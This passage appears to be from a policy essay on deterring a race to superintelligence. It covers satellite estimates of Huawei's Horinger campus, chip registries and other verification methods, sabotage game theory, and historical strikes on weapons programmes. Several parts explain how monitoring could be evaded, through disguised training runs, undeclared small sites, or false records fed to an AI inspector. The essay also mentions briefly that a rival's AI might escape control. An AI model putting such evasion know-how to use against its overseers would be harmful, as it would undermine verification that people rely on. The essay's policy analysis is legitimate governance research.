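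They began by counting the cooling units in satellite photographs. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling limits how much power a building can use. One of the campus's three zones had so few cooling towers that they ruled it out as an AI site. The other two contained four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. To judge which buildings were running, they looked for water vapour above the towers and for the coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in an image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an ongoing record of the site, also uses parked cars as a sign of activity. By August, three of the four buildings seemed to be in use.

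Nobody saw the chips, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the models it was selling about four months earlier. Epoch AI used a reported figure for the area to assume that about 76 per cent of the racks were full. The resulting estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

That is a wide range, but even its top is only about an eighth of Colossus 2, so it seems safe to conclude that Horinger is far behind. An intelligence agency with better satellites and some spies could presumably narrow the range.

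What the chips are doing is much less certain. Cottier and Bye think the campus serves many kinds of users, and infer from Huawei's documents that its servers are mainly for training and running large models, but they can't tell how much of each the servers do. Horinger could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours, by the same arithmetic behind MIRI's treaty that has 16 H100s taking two years. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, so it might take a working day. The campus could therefore break the treaty's limit between one satellite photograph and the next with no visible change to the roof.

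Horinger also holds only a small part of China's computing power. By August it had used about 11 per cent of Huawei's stock of 910C chips, the model used for most of the campus. A government worried about a secret project would have to account for the rest.

### Finding a site that nobody has declared

Photographs are a good way to catch false claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. They still looked unfinished in photographs from August. In Memphis, pictures taken from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site, which had permits for 15.

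In both cases, people already knew where to look. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to detect undeclared data centres easily, but the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large ones without knowing where to look, because they may resemble other large industrial sheds. Heat-sensing satellites might help, but a company that knew about the method could put its cooling equipment indoors, or install extra cooling towers to make an ordinary building look important.

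How hard it is to detect a crossing depends a great deal on where the line is. The Federation's study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. By MIRI's arithmetic, 64 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. At Horinger's ratio of power to chips, they would need about 130 kilowatts, several hundred times less than the smallest site in the study, and a satellite would be unlikely to pick them out in a city. A state racing to superintelligence would want as many chips as it could get, so its project would be much easier to find, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a large commercial one.

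Counting chip purchases helps account for small sites, since they too have to acquire chips. But a country can also use chips located in other countries. Epoch AI estimates how many chips smugglers have moved into China, though it notes that its figures leave out computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, which American rules generally permit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, under which cloud companies check who their clients are.

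### Arnold's four problems

Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers observation the biggest weakness in MAIM. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he gives four reasons to expect governments to get it wrong.

Chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, because a better algorithm can make up for having fewer of them. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which needed far less hardware than its American rivals and surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. But DeepSeek had published V3, the model underneath R1, a few weeks earlier, so officials were surprised partly because too few people in government were paying attention. Governments could also overestimate a rival. Washington might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that China was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national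 cloud service.

Progress may also be too fast for a rival to follow. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within "minutes, hours, or days". In that case, a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before a foreign agency had reported it.

The third problem Arnold raises is that the work is spread over many companies and sites. He counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models and several more in Europe, such as Mistral in France. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily than the United States can, because American companies are lax about security while Chinese ones have close ties to a state that keeps its own citizens under heavy surveillance. Chinese companies do publish many of their models, which anyone can examine, but they can choose what to publish.

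Finally, spying can make the rivalry worse. If an agent copies a laboratory's training code to find out how advanced its work is, the agent's government also gains the stolen code. A government that fears sabotage may spread false information to make its projects look less advanced. If its rival discovers the deception, it will trust reassuring evidence less.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden advances would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that dropping MAIM would not remove the problem, and a treaty would face it too. But under MAIM, leaders would have to order sabotage based on what they can see of a rival's progress, so bad intelligence does more damage to MAIM than to a strategy such as Mazarr's, which relies on being able to absorb an attack.

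### Seeing it and believing it

Even good evidence might not persuade officials in time. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how the United States detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive particles drifting from Kazakhstan. This was unusually clear evidence, but some senior officials refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over until they had seen more.

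Unlike a nuclear test, a superintelligence would produce no fallout for a rival to collect. The essay argues that neither side is likely to know exactly when the other has reached the threshold, or when a recursion has properly begun. Even people with full access to the system may be slow to recognise superintelligence, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence, so both the state that crosses the threshold and its rival could miss it.

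### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose a recursion makes research ten times as fast, and a rival takes a month to notice something unusual, a month to agree on what it means and a month to decide what to do. In those three months the project would make 30 months of ordinary progress, more than four times Pimpale's seven-month estimate of the American lead over China.

This case is simplified, because a recursion probably wouldn't start at full speed. If it sped up steadily from the ordinary pace to ten times that pace over the three months, the project would make about 16 months of progress instead of 30. That is still more than twice the present lead.

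Whether the rival is too late depends on how much research remains before superintelligence. If AI systems doing AI research sped it up tenfold, they would take a year to complete ten years of ordinary research, but only about ten weeks to complete two years of it.

If a recursion takes months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a competent intelligence agency has a reasonable chance of detecting it, at least towards the longer end. They take Abecassis to be warning of days to weeks, though his essay for MIRI gives no figure. If a recursion took only days, better spying would hardly help, because few governments could agree in that time on what they were seeing. Useful warning would have to come earlier, from tracking chips or data centre construction.

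Construction gives plenty of warning. Epoch AI estimates that earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years to go from the first work on the shell to nearly full operation. But switching a finished building from customer service to AI research might take only a day. A rival that watches only from outside may therefore know years ahead that a project will be possible, but not know when it has started. An inspector with continuous access could detect the start much sooner. If raising the alarm and deciding how to respond took one week in total, a recursion that sped up research tenfold would gain ten weeks of ordinary progress instead of two and a half years.

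### Which comes first, the threat or the inspection?

Inspectors need access, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand it. Abecassis, in the same MIRI essay, objects that this is circular. A state's threat to sabotage any project that crosses a line is credible only if the state can tell when a project has crossed it. If the state needs inspectors to tell, it can't use the threat to get them access.

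A state could instead threaten targets that are easier to see, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented, and that governments would have good reason to resist it as blackmail. Even if the threat worked, the state that made it would have to be very careful about trusting what a coerced rival chose to show it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and grow into a system of international verification. States would first get information through espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unpatched flaw in the iPhone or the office messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Staff messages could reveal much that satellites can't, such as which experiments are running and how many AI systems are working on them.

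In principle, this breaks the circle, because a government needs much less evidence to ask for an inspection than to order sabotage, and a refusal is easy to see. But the first step, espionage, works only while security is poor. Companies have commercial reasons to improve their security, and AI that finds software flaws can help them do so. States would therefore have to use espionage to obtain inspections before it stopped working.

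The difference Arnold describes between open and closed societies also makes the bargain unequal. If Beijing can already see much of what American laboratories are doing, it would gain less from formal inspections than Washington would. Washington would then be the one pressing for inspections, with weaker evidence to justify them, and it might be unable to show that evidence without revealing the source.

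### How inspectors could check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 tools for monitoring and controlling AI chips are to being usable. The tools a treaty would need most are the least ready. The table lists the main methods, plus AI inspectors, which are taken from *Superintelligence Strategy*.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
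| Chip registry | Needs engineering but no new research | Chips that never entered the registry, and what any chip is doing |
| Location check | Same, if done in software | Who is using the chip, and for what |
| Workload check | Usable where the operator cooperates | Disguised training, and the purpose of a job |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Undeclared sites, and activity between visits |
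| Computation meter on the chip | Needs research; no working prototype | Gains from better algorithms |
| AI inspector | "Speculative but increasingly plausible" in 2025, according to Hendrycks and colleagues | Work at other sites, and false records that fool it |

A chip registry records each advanced chip's identity and location from manufacture to destruction. This is feasible partly because few factories can make such chips. To check that a chip is where its owner says it is, a trusted server can send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several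 years, which is trivial compared with the price of the chips.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a cruder test that needs no new technology, in which the seller asks buyers at short notice to send chips back. If a company has secretly passed on a tenth of its chips and the seller asks for 30 at random, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is missing. But this works only for chips that come from abroad. Huawei made the chips at Horinger, so American export rules give nobody the right to ask for them, and China would have to agree to its own registry or location check.

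Workload checks are programs that try to infer what chips are doing from signs such as power use and network traffic, without looking at the code. Ansari reports that such programs have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators trying to fool them. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if training runs are rare. If a program is right 95 per cent of the time about every kind of job, and 20 of the 1,000 jobs it checks are training runs, it would catch 19 of them and raise 49 false alarms.

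A workload check could also miss a recursion, because copies of an existing model doing AI research would read, plan and write code, much as they do for paying customers.

On-site inspectors could ask to see training records. Under one technique, still in development, the developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspector picks two successive copies, reruns the training between them on a computer that both sides trust, and checks that the first turns into the second. This can confirm a declared training run, but it can't rule out another run on chips the inspectors don't know about.

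Proposed treaties rely heavily on human inspectors. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras and only four include mechanisms built into the chips. The paper's own scheme follows MIRI's in first gathering the chips into monitored facilities. This makes the later steps easier, but governments would have to accept the most intrusive step before they have learned to trust the inspections.

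An AI inspector would check a site without showing its secrets to people, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't built a back door into the inspector or found a way to feed it false records. Because each government may distrust software built by its rival, the two would probably have to build and test the inspector together. That could take years, and they might not have that long if a project is moving fast.

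*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods for checking compliance, including ways to look for covert projects and to monitor organisations that have declared high-risk work. Its ranking of the methods rests on an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, so it is better evidence of which to pursue first than of whether they would work.

Meters that count a chip's computation would make a compute cap far easier to enforce. According to an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and replacing enough of the old chips would take another four years. If the companies had started when Ansari's paper came out in April 2026, the meters would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts for automated AI research that range from 2028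 to 2033. An agreement reached before AI research is automated would probably have to rely at first on the inspectors, cameras and spies that governments already have.

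## Would threats of sabotage restrain a race or start a war?

Even a government that saw a rival's recursion on its first day would still have to do something about it. MAIM works only if the rival expects that response and fears it enough to hold back. David Abecassis of MIRI lists seven conditions that a deterrent threat of any kind has to meet:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
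2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
6. The threat is potent, meaning that its cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Red lines for AI are hard to define and monitor. If a state can do both, whether its threats restrain the race or start a war depends on capability, will, potency and responsiveness.

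### Does sabotage stop a project or delay it?

Abecassis expects sabotage to do little more than delay AI development. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved copy. Attacks on hardware would have to reach chips of different makes, at many sites, before their operators reacted. Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects. Both sides slow down but continue. He has not yet seen even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admits the sample is small.

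Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident, partly because they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney adds that a developer that suspects tampering may not trust its own models with military work. Sabotage could then make a project less valuable to its government even if it doesn't stop the work.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the project is moving. Suppose a project needs a year of running time, and a rival can keep it offline for four months out of every six. The work then takes three years, long enough for a competitor to catch up or for diplomats to negotiate. But if a recursion has made research ten times as fast, the same work takes about five weeks, and the developer can finish it in a single two-month gap between attacks. Sabotage therefore works best early, when a rival has the least evidence that the project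 is dangerous.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

The threat of retaliation could deter an attack on an AI project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration warned in its 2018 nuclear policy review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

This creates a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja, who use similar American warnings to show that a vague threat can deter. If those warnings protect the American power grid, they may protect American data centres too. The best answer is that smaller attacks would not provoke a nuclear response. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, thinks there must be some threshold below which a state could attack with little or no nuclear risk, particularly if the victim could not prove who was responsible.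 But he also notes that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much. Governments would therefore probably be most willing to carry out the sabotage that delays a rival least.

The leading state could threaten to retaliate by damaging the attacker's own AI industry, but Mueller doubts that this would be enough. A state that is losing the race might accept that damage because the leader would lose more. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten something more valuable than data centres, which would extend the dispute beyond AI.

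China might not want to attack. It could let American companies pay for the hardest research, copy the results and try to apply them better. Delaney also observes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If China did make a threat, the United States might not believe it, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. China could show it was serious by starting with minor sabotage and escalating step by step, but this would also give American companies time to move their work somewhere safer.

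### What does a deterred state give up?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND objected that, under MAIM, a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked.

A threat of sabotage has to be more severe to deter a state that is more likely to succeed. Let *V* be the value of succeeding, *p* the chance of succeeding before a rival can stop the project, and *K* the extra loss from trying and failing. If giving up is worth zero, the state does better to continue whenever *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*. For the threat to work, *K* therefore has to exceed a quarter of *V* when the chance of success is 20 per cent, and all of *V* when it is 50 per cent.

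If leaders think that *V* is permanent dominance over every rival, even a quarter of it far outweighs the loss of a data centre. Abecassis concludes that the threat would probably have to include wider punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Strategists generally consider punishment more likely than denial to cause escalation, so making MAIM a stronger deterrent in this way would also make it more dangerous.

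Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival or pushed it towards safer methods. Their proposal to threaten only the riskiest methods supports a better answer, because a state that gives up recursion can keep the rest of its AI industry. Suppose this industry is worth 0.3*V*, and an attack would destroy it along with the project. Giving up recursion is then worth 0.3*V*, while continuing with a 20 per cent chance of success is worth 0.2 × 1.3*V*, or 0.26*V*. The state should therefore give up recursion even without further punishment.

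But the example depends on the attack also ruining the ordinary industry, which Hendrycks and colleagues want attackers to spare. If attackers spare it, a state that tries and fails keeps its 0.3*V*, and the RAND objection applies again.

Threats of sabotage could also speed up the race. Mazarr argues that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks could then prevent the attack, so a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hurry. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and might start a war if it misread them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They also reject the RAND complaint that MAIM is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage is self-defence. Even if they are right, a government whose data centre had just been attacked would probably not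 see the attack as self-defence.

Leaders also have to weigh all this sensibly. Abecassis thinks caution could help, because a government may be unwilling to risk a huge investment or a war even if the gamble looks favourable. But he also lists reasons a government might be reckless, including domestic politics and the fear of losing its only chance to win. Private companies do most AI development, so a government can take a large risk by not stopping them. Mueller cites Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as a case where strategic desperation led to a disastrous war.

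### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this bargaining model to a possible conflict between people and AI systems, and focuses on two standard reasons why bargaining fails. The sides may misjudge each other's strength, or they may be unable to trust each other's promises.

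Political scientists call the lack of trustworthy promises a commitment problem. It is especially severe when one state is about to become much stronger. The rising state may sincerely promise to treat its rival well, but nobody can enforce that promise later, so the rival may decide to fight while it still can.

Suppose a state would lose 100 units of whatever its leaders value if a rival came to dominate it, and they think there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival's AI project will lead to this. Their expected loss from waiting is 40. If an attack would certainly prevent the domination and their expected loss from attacking is 25, including the risk of a wider war, attacking is the better choice.

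The rival would suffer from the attack too, so it would promise never to take more than 50 units. If the promise were reliable, the expected loss from waiting would fall to 20, and both sides would be better off without a fight. But once the rival is dominant it can take all 100, so its promise does not reduce the expected loss.

Attacking pays only if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of fighting:

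| Situation | Chance of domination | Loss if it happens | Chance the attack prevents it | Expected loss prevented | Cost of attacking | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 100 | 100% | 40 | 25 | Yes |
| Sabotage is unreliable | 40% | 100 | 50% | 20 | 25 | No |
| The rival threatens heavy retaliation | 40% | 100 | 100% | 40 | 45 | No |
| Inspections halve the danger | 20% | 100 | 100% | 20 | 25 | No |
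| Nuclear weapons limit what the rival can take | 40% | 50 | 100% | 20 | 25 | No |
| Leaders are nearly certain of defeat | 90% | 100 | 50% | 45 | 25 | Yes |

Inspections can work when promises don't because they change what the rival can do before it becomes dominant. The last row is the most worrying. Leaders who are frightened enough, whether or not their fear is justified, will attack even if they expect sabotage to fail half the time. If the attack only delays the project, they will face the same choice again once the rival has recovered.

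### Fearon's case against panic

In the 1990s, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon helped make the commitment problem a standard explanation for war. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a nuclear-armed state has much less to lose from a rival's AGI than many strategists assume.

Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended heavily on the size of its army and economy. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker, so even a country that AGI had made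 enormously richer could not safely conquer a nuclear rival.

AGI could change this only by making a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence possible. Fearon thinks neither is likely, partly because nobody could rehearse such a complex operation. He concludes that a decisive first-mover advantage is too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

Fearon also objects that people argue about AGI as if they were playing Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could do anything that physics permits, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere at once. Nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what AGI could not do. For instance, it could not predict which plan of attack a general would choose by tossing a coin in private.

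In the numerical example, Fearon's argument lowers both the chance of domination and the loss it would cause. It should reassure China more than it reassures countries without nuclear weapons. Fearon says little about loss of control, which is half of the case for MAIM, and says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might threaten global security on their own. A nuclear deterrent would do little to reassure a government that expected its rival's AI to escape.

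Even if Fearon is right, leaders could still believe the opposite. He considers a premeditated first strike unlikely, but worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. He expects AGI to do more harm by helping individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and sabotaging a rival's data centres would do little to prevent that.

### What is in Delaney's 25 per cent?

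Delaney reaches his estimate of about 25 per cent by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect disaster if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. By disaster he means the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power.

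The other 75 per cent includes outcomes other than war. In 58 per cent of cases, China either does not expect disaster or does not manage to cause a six-month delay. In the remaining 17 per cent, the attacks work but the United States refuses to back down. It might retaliate or carry on in better-protected data centres. On these figures, effective sabotage leads to restraint about one and a half times as often as it leads to defiance.

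Delaney treats the steps as largely independent. Multiplying their probabilities is correct even if the steps are related, as long as each later probability takes the earlier steps into account. But it is easy to estimate each one separately and forget the connections.

Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI alarms everybody, and the three probabilities are 90, 80 and 80 per cent. In the other, people stay calm, and the probabilities are 50, 40 and 40 per cent. The averages are still 70, 60 and 60 per cent, but the chance of all three steps happening rises to 33 per cent, because alarm makes each step more likely.

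Alarm might instead make both governments more stubborn. If American leaders see the same enormous prize that frightens Beijing, they may be least willing to back down when China is most willing to attack. Changing the last probability to 40 per cent in the alarmed future and 80 per cent in the calm one leaves the averages the same but changes the result.

| How the steps are related | Sabotage works and the US backs down | Sabotage works and the US does not back down |
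|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 17% |
| Alarm makes every step more likely | 33% | 13% |
| Alarm makes China attack and the US resist | 22% | 24% |

In the last row, defiance is slightly more likely than restraint. If nothing is known about how the steps are related, the same three averages allow an overall chance anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Learning how American leaders would react to a frightened China would therefore be more useful than refining any of the three figures.

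The estimate also leaves out the outcome that MAIM's supporters want most, in which Washington expects sabotage and never starts the race. Delaney recognises that this could happen, but his second step requires actual attacks. The chance that fear of sabotage would slow American AI development may therefore be higher than 25 per cent.

### Why both sides might sabotage each other

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. The two countries would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Mutual sabotage is therefore the equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its policy alone.

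The payoffs are illustrative. In the middle column, a state gets 4 instead of 3 by sabotaging a cooperative rival, and 1 instead of 0 by sabotaging a hostile one. In the right-hand column, every outcome that involves sabotage is worth 2 less, to represent a shared danger such as an accident with a hastily built AI system.

| Outcome for one state | Payoff without a shared danger | Payoff with a shared danger |
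|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| It sabotages a cooperative rival | 4 | 2 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | −1 |
| It cooperates but its rival sabotages | 0 | −2 |

When the shared danger is included, a state does better by matching its rival's choice to cooperate or sabotage. Mutual cooperation becomes a second equilibrium, but a state should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

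Root finds a similar pattern. Adding "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated play, or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Adding the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. Repeated play usually encourages cooperation because players can punish cheating later, but that may not work if the winner of one round could become too strong to punish.

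In Hendrycks and colleagues' account of MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make actual sabotage rare. In the basic equilibrium of Root's prisoner's dilemma, however, both sides keep sabotaging each other, much as players do in the exercises that Abecassis describes.

Models like these can show which assumptions lead to conflict, but not whether those assumptions are true. Root's models also treat the United States as a single player, although several competing companies make most of its decisions about AI.

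### How people chose in the Two Moonshots exercises

RAND ran its *Two Moonshots* scenario six times to see how people might advise an American president in an AGI crisis. First, participants learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI. Participants discussed the options with a simulated National Security Advisor and recommended what to do.

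Their recommendations depended mainly on three judgements. People who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a major advantage took aggressive options more seriously, even ones that could destabilise relations with China. People who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American progress, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The third judgement was how much time was left, which depended on what each person meant by AGI. The more aggressive plans would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

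Participants who had the same briefing disagreed for much the same reasons as Hendrycks, Mazarr and Fearon. They also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether AGI would give anyone a lasting advantage. Without that ability, a president in a real crisis would have to rely on the company that was asking for help or on whichever adviser sounded most certain.

Rich Girven describes RAND's exercises as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under deep uncertainty. They are weaker evidence about how people would behave, because the participants could not start a real war or lose a real election. Six runs are also too few to estimate how often a government would choose sabotage. The participants advised only the American side, so the exercises provide little evidence about how Chinese leaders would respond.

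### Earlier attacks on weapons programmes

Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear programmes.

| Case | What the stronger side did | Effect on the programme | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and decided against it | China tested a bomb in October 1964 | No war |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq lost the reactor but expanded its secret work | Iraq did not strike back at the time |
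| Iran, around 2010 | Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium centrifuges | Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium | No war |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Early American estimates of the delay ranged from months to about two years | A 12-day war, then a larger one in 2026 |

In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about acting against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. The following year, Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. A State Department study had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks of an attack. That judgement supports Fearon's view, though the United States was also so far ahead that China could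 not hope to dominate it.

Osirak and Stuxnet show that sabotage does not always start a war. They also support Abecassis's view that sabotage delays programmes more than it stops them. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Historians still dispute whether the Osirak raid slowed Iraq down or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections afterwards ended Iraq's programme.

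Pressure can also help diplomacy. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and extensive inspections after years of sabotage and sanctions, which is roughly how Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to lead to verification, though sanctions probably contributed more than sabotage. The agreement began to collapse after the United States withdrew in 2018. After the 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, so outsiders could see less of the programme than before.

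In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran responded with drone and missile attacks on the Gulf states, as The Stack reported. The 2026 war may have had motives besides the nuclear programme, but the case no longer looks like controlled escalation.

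None of the targets had nuclear weapons at the time, and all were much weaker than the states that attacked or considered attacking. An attack on an American or Chinese AI project would be far riskier. The historical cases are therefore better evidence about how long sabotage delays a programme than about whether a nuclear-armed victim would tolerate it.

### Data centres in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's sites.

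The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the firefighting caused water damage, according to Fortune (2026). Kahn (2026) reported disruption to banking and payments. In July, Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A state much weaker than the United States had put some of Amazon's facilities out of action for more than six months, as long as the delay Delaney estimated.

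But Amazon as a whole kept growing, and it planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Customers with copies of their data could move their work to other regions. The attacks are good evidence that an unprotected site is easy to disable and slow to repair, but they do little to show that a rival could halt a company with sites all over the world. A frontier project that depended on one large campus would be more exposed.

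Iran was also retaliating in a war that had already begun, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article, describes a strategy of answering military strength with economic pain, in which Iran also fired at refineries and tourist attractions. The data centre attacks were punishment, and they hit the kind of ordinary commercial computing that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave alone. They do not show that a government would attack a data centre in peacetime, but they do lend plausibility to Delaney's suggestion that strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already started.

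The damage has also put pressure on the region's plans to become a centre for AI, which Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) values in the billions of dollars. The Emirates are now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burying them would make sense for a country within range of Iranian drones. If the United States and China buried their largest AI projects, each would find it harder to sabotage or monitor the other's.

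## Have states forbidden destabilising weapons before, and did the bans hold?

Rivals who do not want to rely on sabotage could agree to give up the capability they fear. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which lasted 30 years. They were concerned about how either side might act if one had a working defence, rather than about cruelty, which had led governments to restrict poison gas.

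### How the superpowers came to limit missile defence

In his 1966 memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara argued that if American missile defences weakened the Soviet ability to retaliate, the Soviet Union would add missiles until it could retaliate again, and the United States would have spent billions of dollars for nothing. He was already planning the same response to the interceptors the Soviets were building around Moscow. His countermeasures included the Minuteman III with three warheads, so Soviet missile defence helped to produce the multiple warheads that later made silos attractive targets.

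Kosygin disliked the argument when he heard it at Glassboro. According to Read, in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, he was shocked that McNamara had talked about offensive weapons being cheaper than defensive ones, and thought this a commercial approach to the problem. The Soviet side also suspected that Washington wanted to limit only defences. The Americans were "not trying to freeze an advantage", according to a letter sent from Moscow to the US Secretary of State that August (National Security Archive, 1967).

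The cost comparison was also less certain than McNamara made it sound. One declassified American estimate, also in the National Security Archive, mentions earlier studies in which a shield cost two to ten times as much as the weapons needed to overcome it, but puts the two costs at about equal. Even at equal cost, an arms race would have cost both countries money without making either safer.

McNamara did not get his way at once. In a September 1967 speech, he discussed the "action-reaction phenomenon" in nuclear arms but also announced a light missile defence against China, as the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* recounts. By 1970 the Soviet leadership had decided that it did not want a race in missile defences either. According to the National Security Archive, the United States proposed limiting each side to defending its capital, apparently expecting the Soviet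 Union to refuse. The Soviet Union turned out to favour tight limits, and the United States then spent about a year trying to get more sites.

The Americans were not giving up much. The *Special SALT Brief* (May 1972) advised officials to explain that American defences would be limited in any case, and that an arms race might not win political support at home.

### What the treaty allowed

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) banned each side from defending its whole country against ballistic missiles. Each could protect two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional shield. Neither side could develop, test or deploy interceptors based at sea,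 in the air, in space or on vehicles.

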